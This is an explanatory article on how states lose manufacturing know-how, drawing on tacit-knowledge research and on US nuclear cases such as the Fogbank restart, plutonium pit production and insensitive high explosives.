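# Lost manufacturing and design know-how in nuclear weapons and spaceflight programs

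## What know-how is and how a state can lose it

Know-how is the working ability to make or design something, and an organization can lose it while still owning the thing itself. The best-documented losses come from the nuclear weapons and spaceflight programs of the United States. The US Navy's submarines carry W76 nuclear warheads, which need a material called Fogbank. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed to refurbish those warheads, it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make more Fogbank, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programs for Congress. Engineers who went back to the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon, had museum specimens that showed what to make and many drawings that should have covered how to make it, but they still could not simply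 order another. The same worry now extends to artificial intelligence, because people who hand the building of AI systems over to other AI systems might later find that they cannot do it themselves.

A state can lose know-how partly because documents hold only some of what a maker knows. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, then store, copy and send as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody can. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose remark that "we can know more than we can tell" appears in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Know-how combines the two. For example, a machinist gets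 a part's dimensions from a drawing but relies on experience to hear when a cut is going wrong.

The two kinds of knowledge also disappear differently. According to the version of the essay in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, explicit knowledge that has spread widely will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge is more fragile because skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them. Making the thing again then resembles inventing it again, which is what "uninvention" means in the essay's title. But explicit knowledge in weapon programs has not spread widely, so a state can lose it too. These programs classify their documents, keep few copies, and sometimes never write down much of the process.

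### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) provides the classic evidence that documents do not fully convey know-how. It followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser whose initials stand for "transversely excited atmospheric". A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The laser was a fairly ordinary piece of laboratory equipment. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days.

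In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched citations, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain.

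Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. These sources included preprints and internal reports as well as published articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited and telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

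In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins explained one of the obstacles. On a circuit diagram, a line joins a capacitor to an electrode, but its length doesn't show how long the wire should be. A builder who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire up to the electrode then had to be long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to fire. Builders who had seen a working laser made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, perhaps without knowing why it had to be there.

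People with the know-how could also pass on requirements that did not matter. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to a template, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminum banister rail.

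The evidence comes from only seven laboratories, and Collins thought the case probably suited the argument unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned the relevant skills in training. The laboratories also competed with one another, and some knowledge was left out of papers deliberately. A member of the Canadian group said that a published article always proved you had done the work but never enabled anyone else to do it. Collins could not rule out that someone might build the laser from papers alone, since somebody might always reinvent it. The safe conclusion is that papers had not conveyed the skill in this field, and that neither their writers nor their readers could tell beforehand what was missing. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) adds that scientists did not know whether they had the expertise until they tried to build a laser. This is a problem for a state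 that hopes to restart production, especially because there may be no working shop left to visit.

Similar cases exist elsewhere in physics. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, had plenty of papers from Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, but Dennis reports that they often failed without one of Lawrence's students present. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Moscow group that measured how long sapphire crystals ring after being struck. No Western laboratory could match its figures for about twenty years. A Glasgow group did so in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and two separate weeks working with a Russian visitor in its own laboratory.

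Tacit skill of this sort can be turned into equipment. According to Dennis, the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, once depended in each laboratory on a single technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. The difficulty of a restart must therefore depend partly on how much of their skill the original makers had turned into equipment before they stopped.

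### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to think that this early work had lumped different things together, and *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* splits tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational knowledge is tacit only because someone keeps it secret or does not realize that others need to be told. For example, a host who lends out a flat may forget to mention that the key only turns if you pull the door toward you. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, as when a cyclist can balance but cannot say how. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living or working among the members. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how much the finished bread may vary depends on what the people around the baker accept.

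On Collins's account, people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words, but no one can foresee a way to do so for collective knowledge. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective kind, arguing that Collins's evidence concerns only interactions between people, which is not enough to establish facts about a collective. The dispute matters little for manufacturing, since a new employee learns from colleagues what counts as good enough either way.

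Relational knowledge deserves the most attention from anyone about to close a plant, because it is the easiest to save. Collins says that a lot of what the laser builders knew tacitly was of this kind, and a determined interviewer could have written much of it down. But the interviewer would have to know what to ask. The sapphire study describes experimenters who do something in a certain way without realizing that it matters, and visitors who pick up the habit without noticing, so an exit interview would not catch it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes engineers in Iran who had ample documentation but kept losing centrifuges until they traced the failures to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. They found the cause by trial and error, which probably took some weeks.

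### What can go missing

A closed program loses more than skill. A state that wants to make something again may be short of records, experienced people, production facilities or suppliers, or may have no way to test whether the new copy works, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

When records are missing, staff can search old files, ask retired colleagues what they kept, and take surviving examples apart to measure them.

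None of that replaces experienced people. A program that lacks them can bring veterans back while they can still teach, or give new staff real work to practice on and accept that they will be slow. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, the first laboratory, but their first two test devices failed. Dennis attributes this to lack of experience, though Livermore had also set out to build weapons quite unlike those of Los Alamos, which may also have contributed to the failures.

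To restart production, experienced staff need a building, machine tools, safety approvals and firms willing to sell them materials. Replacing a lost plant or supplier requires construction or new contracts, which can delay a restart by years even if no know-how has been lost.

The means of testing gets the least attention. Collins's laser builders could easily tell whether a TEA laser worked, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. Physicists who built gravitational-wave detectors in the same period could not agree whether a detector was working, since they disagreed about whether it ought to be detecting anything. The Glasgow group had a smaller version of the problem. They spent three weeks trying twenty ways to suspend one sapphire crystal, then learned from Moscow that the crystal was not as good as their visitor had said. Without a check that everyone trusts, a builder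 cannot tell bad technique from bad material. The options are to devise substitute tests or accept some doubt about the product.

A country can lose a plant, its experienced staff or its records, but popular accounts tend to say only that it "forgot how" to make something. In answers about Fogbank published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA distinguished the decision to close the plant from the retirements that followed, while GAO criticized the scanty records. An agency that mistakes the loss of a plant for a loss of knowledge will fund an archive and still have nowhere to make the material. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex more broadly, as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, any of which can unravel.

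Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop a state from building a first nuclear weapon, but its program fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. A state restarting a program already knows that the product can work, so it should probably fare no worse in that respect. However, a state that must reproduce an old product exactly has less freedom than one that will accept any design that works.

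### Some parts and dates

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. In a thermonuclear warhead, a fission explosion in the first stage, called the primary, sets off fusion in the second stage, called the secondary. A rocket engine's gas generator is a small burner whose hot exhaust spins the turbine that drives the propellant pumps.

The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in May 1973, and an engineer who was 30 then is now 83. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the pits for US weapons, stopped production in 1989. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, so even a designer who was 30 then is now in their mid-sixties.

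Congress responded to the end of testing by requiring the Department of Energy, in the defense act for fiscal year 1994, to maintain the weapons by other means. The resulting program, stockpile stewardship, maintains both the weapons and the expertise behind them. In January 1996 the department added life extension programs, each of which refurbishes an existing type of warhead to last another 20 to 30 years. The NNSA, a separately organized agency within the department, now runs them.

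### The evidence and its bias

Evidence about lost know-how comes from several sources. Government auditors record costs, delays and management failures. Engineers who have taken old hardware apart report what they had to work out again. Economists have used production records to estimate how fast factories lose accumulated experience, and sociologists and anthropologists have interviewed weapons designers. There are also assessments of whether the stewardship program is preserving expertise.

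All of this evidence is skewed because failed restarts attract study and smooth ones mostly do not. For example, a House subcommittee requested GAO's 2009 audit after the first life extension, of the W87 warhead, had run more than $300 million over its expected cost and about two years late. GAO then concentrated on two of the most significant technical challenges in the next two programs. The cases can therefore show how know-how is lost and what it took to recover it, but counting them gives almost no indication of how often restarts go wrong. The record probably makes loss look more common and more severe than it is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a weapons program can hide a failure that a civilian manufacturer could not. Some losses are also missing from the record because nobody has yet tried to make the item again.

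## Government inquiries into the Fogbank failure

GAO's 2009 audit examined Fogbank's budgets, schedules and lines of authority. The same year, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the nuclear part of the W76, described the technical problems in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. What the material is, what it does and how it is made are classified, so the public record covers only how people lost and regained the ability to make it.

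### How the ability lapsed

The Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in a dedicated building. Production ran from 1975 to 1989, when Y-12 finished with the last batch of W76 warheads, according to Jonathan Last's *The Fog of War* (Washington Examiner, May 2009). In the early 1990s, before anyone had planned to refurbish the W76, the government decided to end production for good and dismantle the plant, according to the *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in full in 2009. Only a pilot plant survived, with a few machines that could make small amounts for tests.

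The people who closed the plant may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Recording a process properly takes time from the people who run it, and the work is useful only if somebody later restarts production.

In 2000, NNSA began the W76 life extension program. It had few records of how Y-12 had made Fogbank in the 1980s, almost all the staff who knew the work had retired or left, and it lacked a plant to make the material.

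NNSA listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks from the start and drew up three safeguards, none of which went to plan. It planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process before full production, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternate material that was easier to make.

### Three safeguards

NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. It wanted the new plant running by March 2005, thirty months before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. It set the construction schedule by working backward from March 2005 and allowed no time for delays.

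The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and hardly anyone there had recent experience of building one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied, and late in the project NNSA told the contractor to meet the stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required earthquake-proof equipment, among other things. The W76 program manager could not settle the dispute because Y-12 ran the construction and answered to a separate office. The manager took the problem to the head of defense programs at headquarters, but this did not resolve it. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available to relearn how to make Fogbank.

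Very little of that trouble was specific to Fogbank. Y-12 was out of practice at opening plants, a loss of know-how that nobody had listed, and it would probably have struggled with a new building for any product.

The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003. NNSA then moved the money to programs it ranked higher at the time, including the W87 and the B61 bomb. It found new funds in 2004, when it saw that the main plant would be late. Staff then learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality and adjusted the process, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned. In the agency's reply to GAO, its principal deputy administrator wrote that funding priorities had kept NNSA from fully carrying out the risk plan for one of the weapons.

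NNSA considered an alternate material in 2000 but dropped the idea almost immediately, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The stronger reasons were that Los Alamos could not show conclusively with its computer models that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way, and that the Navy strongly preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. NNSA did not return to the idea until March 2007.

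The confidence is hard to excuse, because NNSA's own review of the W87 program had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption. (Last credits the warning to GAO, which was quoting NNSA.) The W76 planners wanted the new plant to open early because they had studied the lessons of the W87, but they don't seem to have applied the same lesson to the alternate.

A substitute might also have failed. In the same audit, GAO reported that NNSA had tried to develop a new material for the B61, spent $11 million more than planned, and could not make one that met the requirements. The military had set those requirements in the 1960s and no longer needed them, and once they were changed, NNSA could go back to the original material. It no longer made that material either, but it could salvage some from other B61s it was dismantling. The salvaged supply was sufficient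 partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to be refurbished by about two-thirds. NNSA had no similar option for the W76.

### Bad batches and the bill

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across the design laboratories and production plants, and also started work on the alternate material. Code Blue did not succeed in time for the September deadline, and NNSA postponed the first refurbished warhead until September 2008. Successful production began in spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009).

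GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of it solving the production problems and $23 million developing the alternate material. The remaining $24 million went to keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby in fiscal year 2008, when it had none to assemble. Part of that money kept its technicians in practice.

A figure of $92 million also circulates, but it is wrong because it adds the $23 million for the alternate to the $69 million, which already includes it. Readers of Last's Washington Examiner article could easily have made this mistake, because he described the $23 million and then "an additional $69 million". He also dated Code Blue to September 2007, but according to GAO, NNSA launched it to meet the September date.

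The $69 million counts only what NNSA spent beyond its plans, so it understates the cost of recovering Fogbank. It leaves out the relearning that NNSA had budgeted for and whatever the Navy spent on replacing aging parts in its old warheads while it waited for new ones. The overrun is roughly 2 percent of the approximately $3.1 billion that NNSA expected in fiscal year 2009 the program would cost. That percentage doesn't mean much, because NNSA's estimate had gone from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then to $2.7 billion in successive years, as the number of warheads and the accounting rules changed. GAO complained that this made the actual cost hard to know.

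The delay probably did more harm. The Navy had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on submarines in April 2008 but postponed this by a year. To catch up, NNSA planned to make more warheads each year than it had originally intended, but its production officials told GAO they might not manage this without extra resources.

Deliveries to the Navy lagged behind the September 2008 milestone. NNSA announced in February 2009 that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead, but Ralph Vartabedian reported in the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that the Navy had received none by late May. An engineer at Pantex said that the warhead was in pieces, waiting for a part. NNSA's spokesman replied that a federal council had accepted the design, so the weapon was technically in the stockpile. According to an NNSA email reproduced in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (Lewis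 2009), the missing part had nothing to do with Fogbank. Any tally of the costs and delays caused by the loss of Fogbank should therefore end in September 2008.

### The impurity nobody knew about

None of this explains what was wrong with the batches. For that, the Los Alamos article is the source.

By 2000 most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed it from historical records. They also needed a new plant that met modern health and safety requirements. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes the article on both points and reports its odd conclusion that the new Fogbank was a problem because it was purer than the old.

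The old purification method had left behind an impurity that changed the material slightly, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Nobody had ever recorded this dependence, or tested for or controlled the impurity. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, so the later stage no longer worked properly and the quality of the product fell. The new team traced the failure to this cause, worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it deliberately and monitored the level. NNSA requalified the process in 2008.

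The first makers did not know that Fogbank needed the impurity either, so this knowledge was neither explicit nor tacit. They made good Fogbank because their purification process happened to leave the impurity in. A complete archive of what they knew would have omitted it, and no interview, however long, could have revealed it.

The Fogbank case is worse than the sapphire case, where a visitor could pick up the habit that mattered. No working Fogbank plant remained to visit, and the engineers had good reason to think that purer was better. An engineer who insisted on copying the old purification process exactly, including its flaws, would have been right but unable to explain why.

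Stored samples of the old ingredients and half-finished product might have helped. They would have preserved the impurity whether or not anyone knew it was there, and a later chemist could have compared them with the new materials. This is an inference from the finding, not a Los Alamos recommendation, but it suggests that a plant about to close should keep samples of its materials as well as its written records.

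According to the Los Alamos article, the failures in the new plant resembled failures that the original scientists had noted. A veteran who had seen them before might also have helped by recognizing the symptom and saving time, even without knowing the cause.

After the episode, NNSA knew more about Fogbank than its predecessors had when they closed the plant. Defending itself in its answers, the agency maintained that the new product was "as good as, if not better than" the old one, and cited as evidence that the new material met its design requirements. The Navy had wanted Fogbank because of its record in nuclear tests, but those tests used the old batches. Nobody has tested the new batches that way, so applying the record to them assumes that engineers have now found everything that matters.

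### Lost expertise or bad management

Journalists and arms control groups were debating what the Fogbank delay showed before the first refurbished warheads reached the Navy. To Vartabedian, it seemed to confirm an old worry that the Energy Department was losing its expertise as its Cold War scientists and engineers retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Livermore laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that "we forgot how to make fogbank", although he did not think that the deterrent had suffered. Walter Pincus of the Washington Post took a broader view that August, blaming the lack of a trained workforce and modern facilities as well as failures in the refurbishment system itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted that passage in a reply.

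The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that both reporters had misread GAO. Its first response, a June 2009 post titled *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work*, argued that the audit showed terrible management, "not that they were bound to fail or that technical expertise was lacking". Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Refurbishment Problems Reported* also presented the audit as a list of management failures.

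The Center's claim reflects only half of what GAO found. To support it, the Center quoted GAO's summary but left out, from the middle of the passage, the statement that NNSA lacked the knowledge and expertise for the job. By August the Center was arguing, more defensibly, that poor planning and incompetence mattered "as much, if not more" than the workforce or the buildings.

NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, but in the same answer admitted that retirements had made the job harder. This is hard to reconcile with an article from one of its own laboratories that has "Lost Knowledge" in its title. The impurity partly explains the denial, because the recipe alone had never been enough, and NNSA could have had all of it and still made bad Fogbank.

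Most of those involved had a stake in the answer. Many arms control advocates feared that a loss of expertise could become an argument for resuming nuclear tests, the Los Angeles Times noted. Others had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for an entirely new warhead, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. Nuclear Watch read the Los Alamos article as proof that the job had only needed some emphasis. That reading is strange, because Code Blue was about as much emphasis as NNSA could give and still missed its deadline by a year.

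Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons analyst who runs the blog Arms Control Wonk, agreed that NNSA had "badly managed" Fogbank but did not think this justified alarm about the deterrent. In an earlier post, Lewis (2009) counted 952 of the 1,133 words in the Los Angeles Times article as covering the old Fogbank trouble, although the delay at the time involved a different part.

The loss of know-how mostly explains why NNSA needed safeguards, while management explains why they were not in place when the batches failed. GAO made both points, and people quoted the one that supported their view. The impurity does not fit either explanation very well, since experienced staff would not have known about it and managers could not have planned for it.

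### Whether NNSA could have avoided the delay

According to GAO, NNSA "might have" avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its own plan. GAO's main evidence is that the plant's opening and the first warhead were both a year late.

The dates support this better than GAO's one sentence suggests. The plant opened around March 2006 and was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so relearning took about two years, the time NNSA had allowed. If the plant had opened on time and everything else had gone the same way, good Fogbank would have arrived in spring 2007, with some months to spare.

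For much of its second year, the plant had the laboratories and the other production sites working on its problem as an emergency. If the bad batches had turned up in the spring of 2006, eighteen months before the deadline, NNSA might have treated them as routine and taken longer. NNSA also chose its two-year estimate without knowing that there was an impurity to find. Such a search can take a month or four years, so the estimate may have been right by luck.

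The case for the pilot plant is weaker. More trials would have exposed the problem early only if they used material purified in the new way. With old stock, the plant would have produced good Fogbank and given false reassurance. GAO did not say which material the trials would have used, so nobody can tell how much harm the funding cut did.

The alternate material is the weakest of the three. Work on it began in March 2007, and Los Alamos expected to certify it by the end of 2009, nearly three years later. At that pace, NNSA would have had to start by about the end of 2004 to have it ready for September 2007. GAO itself noted that the computer models had improved since 2001 and that this improvement made the work convincing. An earlier start might have produced a material that nobody could yet certify and that the customer didn't want.

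GAO was probably right about the plant, and its "might have" is fair. But good management would have accommodated the loss of know-how, not reversed it. Even on the original schedule, NNSA had to replace a plant and set aside two years to relearn something Y-12 had done routinely in the 1980s. The $69 million excludes the cost of that work because it was already in the plan.

GAO's auditors read budget requests, project plans and risk documents, interviewed officials in Washington and at the laboratories and plants, and toured three of the plants. These sources are good evidence of what NNSA promised, when it fell behind, what it spent and who had the authority to act. They also show that the pilot work was cut, though the effects of that cut are open to debate.

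The GAO audit is much weaker evidence of what engineers knew than of how the work was managed, because Congress had asked GAO to assess NNSA's and the Defense Department's management. GAO also had no comparable program in which the safeguards had worked to use as a comparison. Its published report does not mention the impurity, although NNSA had requalified the process before the audit ended; the classified version may contain more. A reader with only the published report would conclude that NNSA had run out of time to relearn an old skill, and would not know that part of what it had to learn was new.

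NNSA agreed with GAO's recommendations, but GAO later closed two of the most relevant ones as not implemented. One called for realistic schedules with time for unexpected problems, and the other for better coordination between the managers who build new plants and those who will depend on them. GAO found both failings again in later programs, and it listed continuing trouble with facilities for nearly every material in a warhead, including plutonium pits, high explosives and lithium. This counts a little against the idea that NNSA, as it was then, could have avoided the Fogbank delay. When an agency repeats a mistake across four or five programs, the mistake is better treated as a normal part of restarting production than as a single case of bad management.

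## Audits of other restarted nuclear production

Around the end of the Cold War, the United States stopped making Fogbank and other nuclear products that it later wanted to produce again. Plutonium pits are the largest of the other cases, and a specialized high explosive and a plutonium fuel for spacecraft are smaller ones. All three had problems with plants and suppliers, as Fogbank did. Fogbank production also failed because of something its original makers never knew, which seems less typical. Of the other three, only the explosive has a similar problem on the public record.

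### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats made up to 2,000 pits a year. It stopped in 1989, after federal agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes, and in the early 1990s the government gave up on reopening it. In 1996 the Department of Energy assigned pit production to Los Alamos, which handled plutonium mainly for research. Los Alamos completed its first pit for the stockpile in 2007. It was for the W88, a submarine warhead, because Rocky Flats had not made enough W88 pits before it stopped.

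Los Alamos made 29 or 30 W88 pits before this work ended, sometime between 2011 and 2013. Sources differ on both the total and the final year, so the lower total may leave out a last pit. Either total works out to four to six pits a year, well under 1 percent of what Rocky Flats could make.

Los Alamos completed the next pit for the stockpile in October 2024, about six years after NNSA restarted work on the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles. It was the first W87-1 pit and has since served as the model for later ones, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*. Los Alamos director Thom Mason said the laboratory had exceeded all its production objectives, but he could not say exactly how many pits it had made.

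In April 2026, eighteen months after the first W87-1 pit, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. Both accounts can be true, since making one good pit is different from making them regularly, but people outside the program can't tell from these accounts how fast Los Alamos is making pits. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary*, which covered the testimony, also gives a goal of 100 pits during the Trump administration.

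Military and legal requirements set a higher long-term goal, the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030, GAO reported in January 2023. Officials had told Congress in 2022 that they would miss that date. NNSA has kept the 80-pit goal, which its second-in-command, Scott Pappano, repeated in January 2026, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA No. 2 Committed To A “Two-Site Solution” For Pits*. Los Alamos is supposed to reach 30 a year by December 2028, and a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would make at least 50.

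### The Savannah River plant

NNSA is converting an unfinished factory at Savannah River that was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. NNSA (2021) estimated that the conversion would cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. In February 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* reported a cost of more than $22 billion for the main building and a completion date of September 2035, which officials said might slip.

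On October 15, 2026, the Department of Energy authorized full construction and approved a formal baseline, the cost and schedule against which Congress can judge the project, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reports a cost baseline of $23.5 billion, which covers only the main building. A training center and an administrative building, which NNSA has split off as separate projects, bring the total to about $25 billion, more than twice the top of the 2021 range.

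As of April 2026, NNSA still had no estimate of the 80-pit program's lifetime cost that met GAO's standards. It expected to have one in December. In 2023, GAO found at least $18 billion to $24 billion of potential costs in NNSA's budget documents, and the estimated cost of the main building at Savannah River is now nearly that much by itself. GAO pointed out that the program had reached major milestones, including its first production pit, without an estimate of the total cost.

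The training center is the clearest case of NNSA spending money on skill. Future pit workers will practice there on "like-for-like" equipment, using surrogate materials in place of plutonium, according to Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *NNSA announces approval to begin full construction of SRS specialized training facility* (2026). NNSA first expected the center to cost $370 million. Its estimate passed $2 billion after it decided that the equipment should replicate the main plant's more closely. In August 2025 it dropped some of those requirements. A year later the budget was $1.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Project Management Project Dashboard* (2026). Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* reports that the first operations equipment had arrived by mid-September.

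NNSA apparently doesn't think workers can learn the job from manuals, since it is spending $1.4 billion on a center where they can practice. Workers will learn the equipment and the movements there, but for now they will have to go to Los Alamos to learn how plutonium itself behaves.

### Why pits have taken so long

GAO gives causes for the pit delay but does not say how much of the delay each one accounts for. It attaches a date or a sum to some of them, and the largest sums are for floor space and equipment. Los Alamos has to fit production into a 1970s plutonium building that also houses other programs, and Savannah River has no working plant. At Los Alamos, GAO lists a project budgeted at $1.9 billion to install a basic set of equipment and another budgeted at $529 million for decontamination and decommissioning. In April 2024 NNSA moved items among its equipment projects to reach 30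 pits a year sooner. This nearly doubled the number of items in one of the later projects, which officials then expected to cost more and finish later.

The dates of policy changes are easier to establish than their costs. Congress stopped funding a plan for a large new pit factory in the mid-2000s. The Obama administration postponed a big supporting laboratory at Los Alamos in 2012 and later cancelled it. NNSA settled on two sites in 2018, then reorganized the Savannah River project in January 2023 and again in October 2024. It also required design changes there, including extra space for future work. The best-documented cost increase is for the training center, whose estimate rose more than fivefold, mostly after NNSA asked for better equipment.

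A legal settlement also bars NNSA from bringing nuclear material into the Savannah River plant or installing classified equipment in the main building while the agency completes an environmental review of pit production, according to a public hearing poster by NNSA (2026). The agency expects to publish the final review in early 2027. These limits have probably caused little delay so far, because the building is years from needing nuclear material.

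Safety problems caused two long interruptions. They helped to close Rocky Flats, and in June 2013 the director of Los Alamos halted work in the plutonium building because precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction were weak. The laboratory needed more than three years to resume all of the work. Its W88 run was already over, so the main effect of the halt was lost practice. In February 2026, GAO listed poor management by contractors, poor work by their suppliers and rising prices as the common causes of overruns. It did not list safety stoppages, but its audit covered construction projects, which a halt in plutonium work would hardly affect.

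GAO's list does not include lost pit-making skill either. The closest problem the audit reports is difficulty finding qualified design engineers for Savannah River. This and the contractor's missed targets threatened to delay the final design review from March to September 2026. Y-12 had a similar weakness when it built the Fogbank plant.

This is weak evidence that pit-making skill survived, because GAO was checking budgets, designs and schedules, much as it had with Fogbank. The W88 run may also have helped, since it gave Los Alamos staff experience of finishing pits about a decade before they had to make the W87-1 version. Y-12's only comparable experience with Fogbank came from a pilot plant.

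The same audit covers a project at Y-12 to replace an old building where staff still process uranium for weapons. The replacement is six years late and nearly $4 billion over its original budget, and it accounts for about 80 percent of the cost overruns on the 16 major NNSA projects that had reached construction. NNSA can evidently miss its targets by that much even when the people who do the work have stayed in practice, so the overrun at Savannah River is not a measure of how much pit-making skill the country lost.

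Y-12 can keep using its old uranium building until the new one opens in 2034, so delays there add cost but do not stop production. Savannah River has no such fallback because the government closed and demolished Rocky Flats. It cannot make the 50 pits a year that NNSA wants from it until its new building opens.

Critics argue that the country doesn't need new pits. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, cite a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. The group found that the plutonium in US weapons is aging slowly and gives no reason to doubt the weapons' present performance. If that is right, more than thirty years without a pit factory have done little harm to the existing stockpile.

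### A high explosive that meets its specification

Some nuclear weapons contain an insensitive high explosive, which is unlikely to go off by accident. GAO reported in June 2019 that two American manufacturers supplied it from the late 1970s, but demand fell after the Cold War and both had stopped by 1993. The Defense Department then bought it from a British firm until that firm's plant closed in 2005. In 2007 the department and NNSA began working together to restore American production. The Army's Holston plant in Tennessee started making the explosive in 2014, after a 21-year gap in American production.

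The restart was cheap compared with a pit factory. Contractors at Los Alamos told GAO that it had cost about $13 million and added three and a half years to the original production schedule. By 2019 the Defense Department had approved the new explosive for conventional weapons, but NNSA had not approved it for nuclear ones. Parts made with it still did not consistently meet requirements in March 2025, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025).

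Holston can make an explosive that meets NNSA's written specification but may not perform correctly once it leaves the plant. The specification may not be precise enough, and two laboratories have proposed changes to it. This is the closest parallel to Fogbank, because in both cases people worked from documents that seem to have left out something the product needed.

Ordinary tests reveal the problem with the explosive, so NNSA can tell whether the parts are good. But detecting a bad part does not explain why it is bad, and after eleven years of production NNSA still did not know exactly what to ask Holston for.

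NNSA staff call some other explosive materials "magic barrel" materials because they are hard to make, perform in a unique way and exist only in small amounts. Sometimes only one container or batch ever met the required standard. In 2019, one small container remained of a material that a plant in Ohio had made for Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories. The plant had closed in 1994, and the person who designed the process had died. Sandia was trying to restore production, but contractors told GAO that copying such materials exactly was nearly impossible because too many conditions had affected the original batches and the ingredients had often changed since.

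Explosives are a better case than pits for comparing causes because GAO also counted the problems. NNSA had identified 66 risks across the supply chains for 11 products. An old process that nobody understood well was a risk in four of the chains. Finding and approving a new supplier was a risk in eight. Products that failed their tests and equipment that was outdated or hard to maintain were each a risk in seven.

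By that count, lost knowledge is a smaller problem than lost suppliers. The count probably understates the loss of knowledge, since a product can fail its tests because nobody understands the old process. It also gives minor and serious risks equal weight. None of the material or manufacturing problems had delayed a weapon by March 2025, and NNSA was rationing its old stock of the insensitive explosive to prevent delays.

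NNSA's best remedy is probably its plan to order more regularly, so that suppliers stay in business and their workers stay in practice. Some of its orders make up only 1 to 3 percent of a supplier's production, which gives the supplier little reason to keep a difficult process going between orders. The agency has also compiled a master list of explosive materials, with their suppliers and known production problems.

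New buildings help too. In May 2026, NNSA completed an explosives science facility at Pantex to replace 15 buildings from the Second World War (Jamison, 2026, *NNSA Opens New High Explosives Facility at Pantex to Support Nuclear Modernization*). In February, GAO had listed the project as about a third over its original budget.

### Plutonium-238 for spacecraft
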